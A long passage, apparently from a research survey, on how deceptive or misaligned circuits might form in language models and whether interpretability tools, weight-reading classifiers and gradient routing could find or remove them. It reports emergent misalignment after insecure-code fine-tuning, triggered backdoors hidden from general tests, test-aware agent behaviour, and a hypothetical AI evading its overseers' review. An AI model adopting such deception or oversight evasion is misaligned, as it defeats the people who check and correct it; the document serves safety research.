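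The other tests used Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from throughout training. In 32 cases where a capability depended on at least two parts, Dong deleted one part and measured how much of the capability survived. The median was 17%. If each part contributed its own share, between 50% and 83% should have survived, and all 32 cases fell below their predicted value. Deleting a random other head did no damage. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a head counted as a part only if deleting it destroyed the capability, so the selection favored steep drops to some extent. Also, a finished circuit that fails without one of its parts may still have been somewhat useful when it was half-built.

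Dong's forecasts are more impressive. In Pythia, the previous-token head forms before the induction circuit that depends on it, and in five models the ratio of their formation times was about 1.24. Dong held this ratio fixed to predict when induction would form in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six were Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the data, so the test was mostly on similar models, though OLMo-1B, from another family, had almost exactly the same ratio. The forecast can be made while the induction score is still flat, but it requires knowing which head to watch, and Dong took that from earlier research on induction heads.

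Dong treats circuit formation as a rare escape from a stable state, as physicists treat the first crystal in a cooling liquid. This requires assuming "mixing", which means roughly that training passes through the available states thoroughly enough before the circuit forms for the standard mathematics of rare escapes to apply. Nobody has proved this for transformers. The waiting times in the hardest settings had the shape that the assumption predicts, which is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. The models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the forecasts covered only induction.

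Dong also withdrew some results because the networks had learned a shortcut. In one task, each new number was the sum of the $K$ numbers before it (modulo 64). With $K = 3$, the sequence 2, 3, 4, 9 continues with 16, which is 3 + 4 + 9. But 16 is also 2 × 9 − 2, and this rule needs only two earlier numbers however large $K$ is. When $K$ was 3 or more, the networks learned this rule, so the time their circuits took to form stopped growing with $K$. Dong found this out by testing them at positions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Training had built a different circuit from the intended one even in a toy task that the researcher had designed, and this wasn't visible in the ordinary score.

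If the theory is roughly right, it bears on the first claim. Suppose a deceptive circuit needed a way to recognise tests, a goal of its own and a way to suppress behaviour that would reveal it, and that none of these lowered the loss without the others. Training would then almost never build the circuit from nothing. This is a more precise version of the point that a search algorithm may be useless until most of it is in place. But Dong stresses that real circuits form in stages, and that parts with uses of their own appear early and easily. Recognising tests could well be such a part. The chance that training completes the circuit therefore depends on how many parts are still missing.

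### Circuits in competition

A circuit also has to form before another mechanism does the same job. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers, each on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network could memorise the chains, identify which one had produced a sequence, and recall that chain's probabilities. Alternatively, it could form an induction head and count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also works for chains that were not in the training set.

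The networks memorised when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and formed the general circuit when trained on more. Of 64 networks trained at this boundary, on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed the induction head early and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps, with few in between.

The researchers explain this as a race between the two circuits. Whichever predicts better early on gets more influence over the output and so receives more of the gradient, while the other stalls. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing down learning in the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, moved the boundary up by about a factor of two. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity moved it up tenfold. A circuit can therefore lose even if it would have been better in the end. The circuit that wins early can also be displaced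 later. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks first generalised and later drifted into memorising, which gave a lower training loss.

Even if a detector finds no dangerous circuits in one training run, they may form in another run with the same data and a different seed. If it checks partway through a run and finds none, they may also form later in that run.

Gibson and colleagues disagree with Dong about why the change is abrupt. Let $u$ stand for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and $v$ for how strongly the second layer matches on what it finds there. Near the plateau where the network waits before the induction head forms, they find that the loss is approximately

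$$\mathcal{L}(u, v) \approx \mathcal{L}_0 - c_u u - c_v v$$

with both coefficients slightly above zero. Each part therefore gets a weak push of its own, which is a form of partial credit. The two grow steadily until they are large enough for the loss to drop off a cliff, so no rare accident is necessary. To check this, the researchers altered the sequences to remove the correlation behind $c_u$. In the reduced version of the network that they used for the theory, $u$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted.

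Both accounts could be right about their own tasks. Dong's odd-or-even task excludes such pushes by design, while ordinary text probably contains many of them. Dong also found that waiting times are nearly fixed when few parts have to line up. If concerning circuits form by steady pushes, a detector would have something to measure while they grow, but if they form by rare coincidences, it might detect only the parts that are useful for other purposes.

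There is also a theoretical reason to think that training might stay with a bad solution for some time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take it from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems choose between solutions. After $n$ examples, a solution with average loss $\ell$ and complexity $\lambda$ gets a score of approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

and the lowest score wins. Imagine a simple misaligned solution whose loss is 0.01 higher than that of the intended solution, but whose complexity is lower by 5. It would win until about 4,200 examples had come in, and then lose. The theory describes Bayesian inference, in which all possible weights compete at once, and whether gradient descent follows it is a hypothesis. Small transformers do something similar, however. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports that networks trained on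 Markov chains first settle for predicting from how common each state is, and gives evidence that such simpler solutions delay the better one.

### Misalignment that appears in fine-tuning

None of these circuits is dangerous. The closest example to a dangerous one whose formation researchers have studied comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively, and said that AI should enslave humans.

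After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote them.

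The size of the effect is open to dispute. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up work, objected that replications with the open model Qwen2.5-32B found rates of only about 4–6%, and that the more striking results came from test questions that were hand-picked or formatted to resemble the training data. A rate of 6% is well above zero for a model that nobody trained to give such answers, but it is much lower than 20%.

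Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who did the follow-up work, built cleaner examples. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% before, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They could also produce it with a very small change to the weights, a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Instead of adjusting every number in a weight matrix $W$, training adds the product of one column of numbers and one row:

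$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training the adapter means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The adapter measures how strongly one pattern, $a$, is present in the incoming activations and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, $b$, to the output. Researchers call such a pattern a direction because a list of activations can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space.

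With so little to track, Turner and colleagues could see when the misalignment appeared. The adapter learned the direction it needed within a narrow window of training steps, and this change corresponded to a shift in behaviour in every model they studied. Misalignment had emerged more gradually in the original insecure-code models, but neither pattern resembles the long, hidden build-up in grokking. If this case is typical, examining a model's internals would show where the misalignment is, but might not give much more warning than frequent tests of behaviour.

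Training on bad code makes a model bad in general, not just at code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) explain this with the finding that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than one limited to the training topic. This is a little like how training favors the rotation circuit in grokking, except that here the more efficient solution is the harmful one.

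Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training can produce broadly unacceptable behaviour that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about deceptive circuits, since a model that openly recommends enslaving humanity isn't hiding anything. Some versions are closer to deception. *Emergent Misalignment* also describes models fine-tuned to write insecure code only after a particular trigger. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that mixing in harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, can hide the misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resemble the original training examples. The resulting model has a hidden flaw that nobody planned, although its developers did train it on harmful examples.

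### New machinery or old machinery redirected

*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023) argues that training would rarely need to build deceit from scratch, because a language model already learns to imitate it during pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from the internet, books and other sources. That text includes many millions of examples of people deceiving each other. To imitate them well, the model has to learn several complicated skills, such as inventing plausible lies, tracking what the other person believes, and keeping a consistent false story separate from the true one. If later training accidentally rewards deceit, it is much more likely to adapt these existing abilities than to develop them again.

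The essay argues that pretraining is unlikely to produce deceit except by imitation. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, so a part of the model that served only a hidden character would be as dispensable as Christiano's 100 spare gates, and training would gradually reuse its weights. One of Dong's toy experiments fits this argument well. Once no data supported a finished circuit, performance fell to chance within 200 steps, but when even 2% of the data still supported it, the circuit survived in all eight runs. The argument is less convincing for a deceptively aligned model of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, because such a model would use much of its hidden machinery throughout training to work out how to behave well.

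Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, is riskier on this account because the feedback is sparse and the scores can be wrong. For example, hurried human raters might slightly prefer flattery. A pretrained model already has representations of flattery, sycophancy and deceit, and may have links between them. Training could then teach the model to flatter people while pretending to be honest before it taught real honesty, because, in Dong's terms, nearly all of the parts would already be in place.

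Research on emergent misalignment has since given this account a lot of support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of directions, linked to the characters a model can portray, that the researchers extracted before any harmful fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, but the rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. When they instead added the directions to the original model, misalignment rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%. Because both removing and adding the directions had the expected effect, they are unlikely to be a mere by-product.

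Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such directions. They compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into features that are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. The villain persona may come from pretraining, but something also has to connect it to the role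 of answering users.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead holds that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, so the model loses a restraint. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage the model's whole repertoire of characters, making them less distinct. Vetter and colleagues found weakened safety features, which fit eroded safety training about as well as they fit a strengthened villain character. None of these explanations involves the model developing elaborate new mechanisms for harmful behavior during fine-tuning.

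The signs of a deceptive circuit would be quite different depending on whether training builds it from scratch or redirects an existing circuit. If training builds it from scratch, comparing the weights before and after should reveal a component with no counterpart in the pretrained model. The circuit should take a while to form, and its early versions should be clumsy enough for ordinary tests to catch some of the model's lies. A detector trained on a pretrained model's imitations of liars might miss the circuit completely, because a new mechanism needn't resemble the one behind those imitations.

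If training redirects existing circuits for deceit, then every capable language model contains them, and a detector that responds to their presence will flag harmless models too. A detector should instead track when the model uses them. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* predicts that their activity should fall as a model learns to be honest, except where the model is playing a liar or discussing lies. Activity that rises or never stops would be the warning sign, and snapshots taken during training could show it. The change in the weights might be as small as a rank-1 adapter, and there might be little time to notice it, since *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a link to broad misalignment from the first step of fine-tuning. But developers could prepare the detector in advance, using the pretrained model to generate as many labelled examples of imitated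 deceit as they liked. Nothing in that model's training would have rewarded it for disguising how it produces them.

A circuit could also consist almost entirely of old parts and lack only one connection between them. By Dong's estimate, it would form about as quickly as any other circuit with one part missing, and that connection would be the only new thing for a detector to find.

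## Whether the dangerous behaviour would be a separable part

Researchers could isolate the circuits for dates, repeated text and modular addition partly because each does a job that can be stated as a rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence. "Deceive the developers" describes the behaviour of a whole system rather than a rule of this kind, and a network might deceive them without having any part that corresponds to deception. So the second of the five claims, that a concerning circuit would be separable enough to find, is more doubtful than the successes with harmless circuits suggest.

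### Describing an agent and describing an algorithm

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. This doesn't require a false statement, since a feint in football or an omission can also deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that the deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. Both definitions describe the deceiver as an agent with beliefs and intentions.

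*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 post, argues that this vocabulary creates a problem for interpretability. We can treat a system as an agent and attribute beliefs and desires to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Or we can describe the algorithm it runs, as circuit research does. Nobody has worked out in general how to get from one description to the other. The post therefore argues that even a lot more progress on circuits probably wouldn't be enough to build a reliable deception detector.

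*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a simple example of output that looks deceptive without a deceptive mechanism behind it. A program tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Someone who judged only the output would call this deceptive, even though the program consists only of two coin tosses.

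Shkolnikov would want evidence that the model favours a false answer because it benefits from misleading someone. Suppose a model can keep its gains from an illegal trade only if it hides the trade. It can protect those gains by denying a trade that happened, but not by admitting to one that didn't, so if it prefers the first falsehood to the second, that is some evidence of deception. But a model that generally tends to answer "no" would show the same preference. A more convincing test would be to vary how much the model can gain by misleading the recipient and check whether its preference changes too.

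The kind of deception also affects what mechanisms one should expect to find inside a model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a classification of deception from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, while a poker player bluffs by predicting what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues expect that, by default, such simple deceptive reflexes have their own separate mechanisms. Researchers who find the mechanism for one reflex may therefore learn little about other reflexes or about bluffing.

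### How the two descriptions could be related

Detection would be easiest if one variable in the algorithm corresponded to one state of the agent. Refusal seems to work roughly like this. In some chat models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that reliably triggers refusal, so we can describe the model's decision to refuse by how strongly that direction is present. If deception had such a variable, a simple classifier could detect it. Smith and colleagues point out that the variable needn't cause the deception. A feature that marks statements as false, whoever makes them, would also help a lie detector.

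Deception could instead be a composite of simpler states. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* takes this as its working hypothesis and lists five capabilities that strategic deception is likely to need or benefit from: a model of the world that includes other agents' beliefs, a model of oneself, a model of the user, the pursuit of long-term goals, and hidden reasoning. Some or all of these might have variables of their own. But most of them are also useful for honest work. A good tutor, for example, has to keep track of what the student wrongly believes. A detector would therefore have to recognise a particular combination of capabilities, used for a particular purpose. On the other hand, current models already have several of these capabilities to some degree, so researchers could study them without waiting for a model to scheme.

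A third possibility is that a network implements the same behaviour in several slightly different ways, perhaps depending on how someone phrases a question. If a circuit had two interchangeable copies, a search like ACDC would discard the first copy it tested, because the second could take over, and then keep the second. Deleting the reported circuit from the original network would therefore not stop the behaviour.

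In the hardest case, the agent-level state has no compact counterpart. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider travels across the grid, although gliders appear in none of the rules. The post's other example is a chess program that searches through a tree of possible moves. It plays move A over move B because the positions it reached after A were better on average. In a sense it knows that A is better, but no single fact about the algorithm amounts to that knowledge. Smith and colleagues add that such a program could regularly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece unblocks an attack by another, without having any feature for them. An opponent could learn to expect the pattern, even though each instance arose independently from the search. Looking for the deception circuit might then be like the mistake of Gilbert Ryle's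 visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

Lewis Smith had made the chess argument a year earlier in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He argued against the view that a network explicitly represents everything it computes with, so that one could list all its features and check that each is safe. He noted that many animals pursue reproductive fitness quite effectively through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal anywhere. He accepted that networks represent many things explicitly, and that looking for those representations can turn up worrying examples, but he objected to treating a list of features as a guarantee of safety. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

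These examples show that a behaviour doesn't need a corresponding part, but they don't show that deception in language models lacks one. Smith and colleagues themselves think that exactly this kind of tree search is not very plausible in a language model. A small classifier could also read a good deal about Leela's look-ahead from its activations. Even a program that relies on tree search has to store the move it picks, but as Smith observed, this records the decision and not the reasons for it. Detecting deception depends on the reasons, because a record of the decision to say something false would look much the same for a lie as for a mistake.

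### Representing deception without practising it

Rohin Shah once described a deliberately crude version of a variable for deception, a neuron that detects whether one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive the other. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, replied that many honest AIs would have such a neuron because the concept is useful, so finding one in the weights would prove little. He also saw no hope of catching a deceptive model by watching whether the neuron fired while the model was talking to you.

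Shah agreed with these criticisms. He had meant only to suggest why the problem might be easier than it first appears. For example, an adversary searching for inputs that make a model misbehave could use the neuron as a guide. Filan did think a much more sophisticated analysis of the weights could work, if it revealed how the model evaluates and plans and showed that the model would prefer to deceive in some situations. Such an analysis would provide evidence about how the model uses the concept.

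There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes using a tool that shows which labelled features are active in a model to examine obvious examples of strategic lying, some from a game and others from a simulated stockbroker who trades on inside information. The features labelled as related to deception didn't activate. A plausible explanation is that researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, so a "deception" feature may respond to text about deception, whereas a broker's false report is text about trades.

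*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selected features by their effects instead. The researchers gave a model a secret key and counted its answer as non-deceptive if it revealed the key. They strengthened or weakened one feature at a time by five times its original activation, and kept the feature if the answer flipped. This produced 112 "deception features", which is more consistent with deception being a composite than a single variable. But withholding a key isn't necessarily deceptive, and a feature that made the model more obedient could also flip the answer, so the 112 features probably have quite different functions.

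Researchers have also located parts of a model that are involved when it lies on request. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) cites earlier work that intervened on 46 such attention heads. These lies are probably easier to locate than hidden deception, because the model is explicitly told to lie.

### Deception assembled from harmless reasoning

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of an AI's thoughts. If deceiving its operators would advance an AI's objectives, that is a fact about the world. An AI that is good at finding and using such facts will tend to find this one too, by combining generally useful ways of thinking that each look harmless on their own.

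His example is an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by humans and has been trained to shut down any reasoning that resembles deception. It notices that long instructions cause delays. This happens because the operators stop to review the instructions, but reasoning about review is too close to deception, so the AI keeps abandoning that line of thought. A monitoring process detects the problem and tries a general remedy, which is to translate the task into an abstract graph and solve it there. The graph has nodes for the operators and numbers for how carefully each of them checks. The solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the large one. The AI has found a way around its overseers without doing anything that matched what it had learned to avoid.

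If this is right, the "concerning circuit" would be most of what makes the AI competent. Developers could train it not to think about evading review without making it much less capable, but they couldn't train it not to look at problems from a new angle. Soares thinks they could either build an AI whose objectives deception really wouldn't serve or ensure that it never combines its abilities in this way. He thinks the second option would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's reasoning than people tend to assume.

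Soares calls the story fanciful and says he doesn't expect real systems to follow it. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a graph when a more ordinary way around the restriction should be available, and Soares thought this a fair question. The argument also has no experimental support. Still, it would be surprising if a system that plans well never planned around its overseers merely because it had learned to avoid particular thoughts. The argument is strongest against a detector that inspects components or single steps. A detector that could read what a plan is about might still notice the plan in the story, because that plan represents which operators check carefully.

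### Shared directions in misaligned models

The best evidence that something dangerous can be separable comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. For each model they computed a single misalignment direction, the difference between average activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports the details. The cosine similarity between two models' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction at every layer of one model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at one layer cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

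That is a strong result for a single direction, but all the models were small modifications of the same original, so they already had much in common.

They also had similar training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, noticed that the datasets with matching directions all consisted of requests for advice, and tested data in other formats. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code, with the same content, produced a direction with a similarity of 0.46 to the original one.

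They then tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Without intervention, it gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A detector based on the supposedly shared direction would have failed here, and a repair based on it would have made the model worse.

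Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the harmful training examples. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't just switch on a general evil persona.

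This seems to conflict with the evidence for a persona subspace, but the two results may come from measuring different things. The subspace came from an unmodified Qwen model that read the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The resulting directions overlapped substantially across four domains, including code. A model could have a shared representation of recklessness even if fine-tuning on advice and fine-tuning on code affected it differently. It would then be reasonable to look for a family of directions instead of one.

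### How modular trained networks are

Researchers can also test more generally whether trained networks divide into parts, without first choosing a behaviour. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treated networks as graphs and looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than randomly initialised ones. Training changes the sizes of the weights, which could produce clusters by itself, so Filan also compared each network with versions that had the same weights in shuffled positions. The trained networks were often more clusterable than these too, so the sizes of their weights alone did not explain the clustering.

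Strong connections within a group of neurons don't show that the group has a function. Filan and his collaborators tested this by disabling groups and measuring how much the network's performance fell, and by checking how consistently the neurons in a group responded to the same input features. Many groups scored higher on these measures than random groups of the same size, but some did not. The networks were mostly image classifiers, so the results provide little direct evidence about language models. They do make it less likely that trained networks in general are too tangled to separate into parts, but a network can have modules without having one for the behaviour that worries developers.

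The thesis ends with a less encouraging case, in which Filan trained networks to predict rewards in CoinRun, the video game where an agent collects a coin. The networks had low error on ordinary test data but made bad predictions in unusual situations. Interpretability tools showed that the networks didn't adequately represent the features that mattered, but didn't make clear what they were computing instead.

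### Making a part separable on purpose

If training doesn't reliably produce separable parts, developers could try to impose them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, information about the error flows backwards through every connection. Gradient routing multiplies this flow by a number $\alpha$, which developers can set separately for each connection and each training example:

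$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a component, and the sum covers every component $u$ that receives the output of $v$. The tildes mark the modified gradient. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0, the example has no influence on learning through that connection. Only the learning changes, and the network still uses all its parts to produce an answer. Developers can therefore send everything the network learns from dangerous examples to one region, then delete that region or monitor its activity.

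Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests. They added extra neurons, directed the learning from selected words in the forest stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the added neurons have learned something useful about forests, they also help predict the unlabelled forest stories. The network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training does less to teach the rest of it the same thing.

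Absorption also extends to related subjects. When the researchers sent learning about the word "California" to a single number in the activations, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with that number too. In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they sent learning about 20 virology-related words to one region. They then deleted the region, repaired the model briefly on ordinary text, and retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. But the separation wasn't clean, because the deletion had initially raised the loss on ordinary text more than the loss on biology, before the repair.

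In their most relevant experiment, an agent on a 5×5 grid can go to a diamond or a ghost. The developers want it to go to the diamond, but they can only sometimes check which one it reached, and the agent can see when they can check. Ordinary training, with a penalty for reaching a ghost when the developers could check, produced an agent that avoided ghosts in those cases and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. This is a small, harmless version of a circuit that responds to signs of testing. With gradient routing, checked visits to diamonds trained one module and checked visits to ghosts trained another, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With checks available for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

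To use the method, developers must decide in advance which examples to route, where to send them, and how strongly, and the results are sensitive to these choices. Because of absorption, they don't need to label every example, but they do need to label some. In the grid, the developers knew that ghosts were the problem and could recognise one when they were able to check. For deception, they would need examples of a model actually deceiving someone, not just text that mentions deception, and they would have no examples of a behaviour that nobody has thought of. The model must also still be able to act sensibly after the deletion. If deception arose from general problem-solving, as in Soares's story, there might be no region that developers could delete without removing abilities the model needs.

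### Tests for a particular case

Three experiments would provide strong evidence about whether a suspected circuit is separable. If it is, removing it should stop the behaviour and change little else, and inserting it into a network that lacks the behaviour should produce it. The same structure should also appear when developers repeat the training with different random seeds.

The persona subspace shows how hard the removal test is to pass. Removing it during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. But removing the persona subspace also kept the model from giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character.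 Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead of during it eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, so the model may have had other ways of producing the same behaviour.

A removal that appears to work can also be superficial. In the same study, the researchers edited a model's weights to clear the subspace, then injected the misaligned direction at increasing strengths. The edited model started to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited one. When they extracted the direction again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. A removal test should therefore include an attempt to bring the behaviour back.

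The subspace does better on insertion, because adding it produced misaligned answers and adding a random direction of the same strength produced none. But the unmodified model, from which the subspace was taken, had given no misaligned answers before the insertion. Passing this test shows that a structure can produce the behaviour. To show that a particular model uses it, researchers would also need to observe the structure operating when the model misbehaves without their intervention.

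The evidence on whether the same circuit recurs across networks is mixed. Three published models with emergent misalignment had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But changing the format of the data broke the pattern in experiments by Li and colleagues, and the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues sometimes formed different circuits when only the seed changed. A circuit could therefore pass the removal and insertion tests in one network without recurring in others. It would be a real, separable part of that network, but a detector trained to recognise it there would be unlikely to recognise its counterpart in another.

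## Detectors that read weights

Researchers can make as many labelled examples of backdoors as they like, which they can't do for concerning circuits that form by themselves. To create a backdoor, they add training examples that pair a chosen trigger with a chosen wrong answer, and the network learns to connect the two. A program can repeat this thousands of times with different random seeds and record which networks it tampered with. These labelled networks made it possible to try Barnett's checker in its most literal form, a classifier that takes in a network's weights and outputs the probability that the network has a backdoor.

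A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to hit on it, but the weights that produce the backdoor are there all along.

### A classifier whose inputs are networks

Let $\theta_i$ be the full list of weights of network $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the network has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The detector $D$ has its own weights, $\phi$, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the $\phi$ that minimises the cross-entropy over $N$ labelled networks:

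$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log D_\phi(\theta_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-D_\phi(\theta_i)\big)\Big]$$

A backdoored network adds about 0.1 to the summed loss if the detector gives it a 0.9 probability of being backdoored, and about 2.3 if the detector gives it a probability of 0.1. The detector is trained like an image classifier, except that each example is an entire trained network.

Detecting backdoors from weights works with little effort on very small networks. *MLDS* (2021) describes simple classifiers that learned from 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks per task and separated the two kinds with high accuracy on four of five tasks. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model, a network that takes another network's weights as input, on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers that sort small photographs into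 ten categories. It was more than 99% accurate when the triggers in the test networks came from the same distribution as those in training. For other triggers, they report "some success". The result on other triggers matters more for a detector meant to find something nobody anticipated.

### Size and ordering

The first obstacle is the size of the input. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, so even the simplest classifier, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results, would need 124 million coefficients. With only a few hundred labelled networks to learn from, it could easily find coefficients that fit them all by chance.

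The second obstacle is that the same network can have many different lists of weights. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons, where $[z]_+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$f(x) = 3\,[2x]_+ + 5\,[-x]_+$$

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output might have the weights (2, −1, 3, 5), read in order. If the two hidden neurons swap places and take their connections with them, the list becomes (−1, 2, 5, 3), but the network computes the same function. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such orderings, so a layer of ten has 3,628,800, and two layers of ten have about 13 trillion combined. Networks trained from different random starting points will generally put similar neurons in different places, so a detector can't learn that the weight in position 7 is suspicious.

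One approach is to build a detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of a network's neurons. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes two families of such designs. Those that treat the network as a graph tend to be slow and use a lot of memory, while those that share weights between positions usually need careful redesign for each type of network.

A cruder response is to show the detector many reordered copies of each training network. Atkinson tried this with 60,000 networks, each trained to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object. The meta-model had to identify the kind of object from the weights alone. Its top ten guesses included the right answer 47% of the time at first, and 86.2% of the time with up to 400 reordered copies of each network. But the meta-model had 400 million parameters and read only the 400,000 weights in which the networks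 differed.

The third response is to discard the order, by sorting the weights in each layer or by computing summary statistics that don't depend on it. This takes little compute and is often effective, but it loses the information about which neuron connects to which.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. In each round, evaluators trained clean and trojaned models for a task, then ran research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

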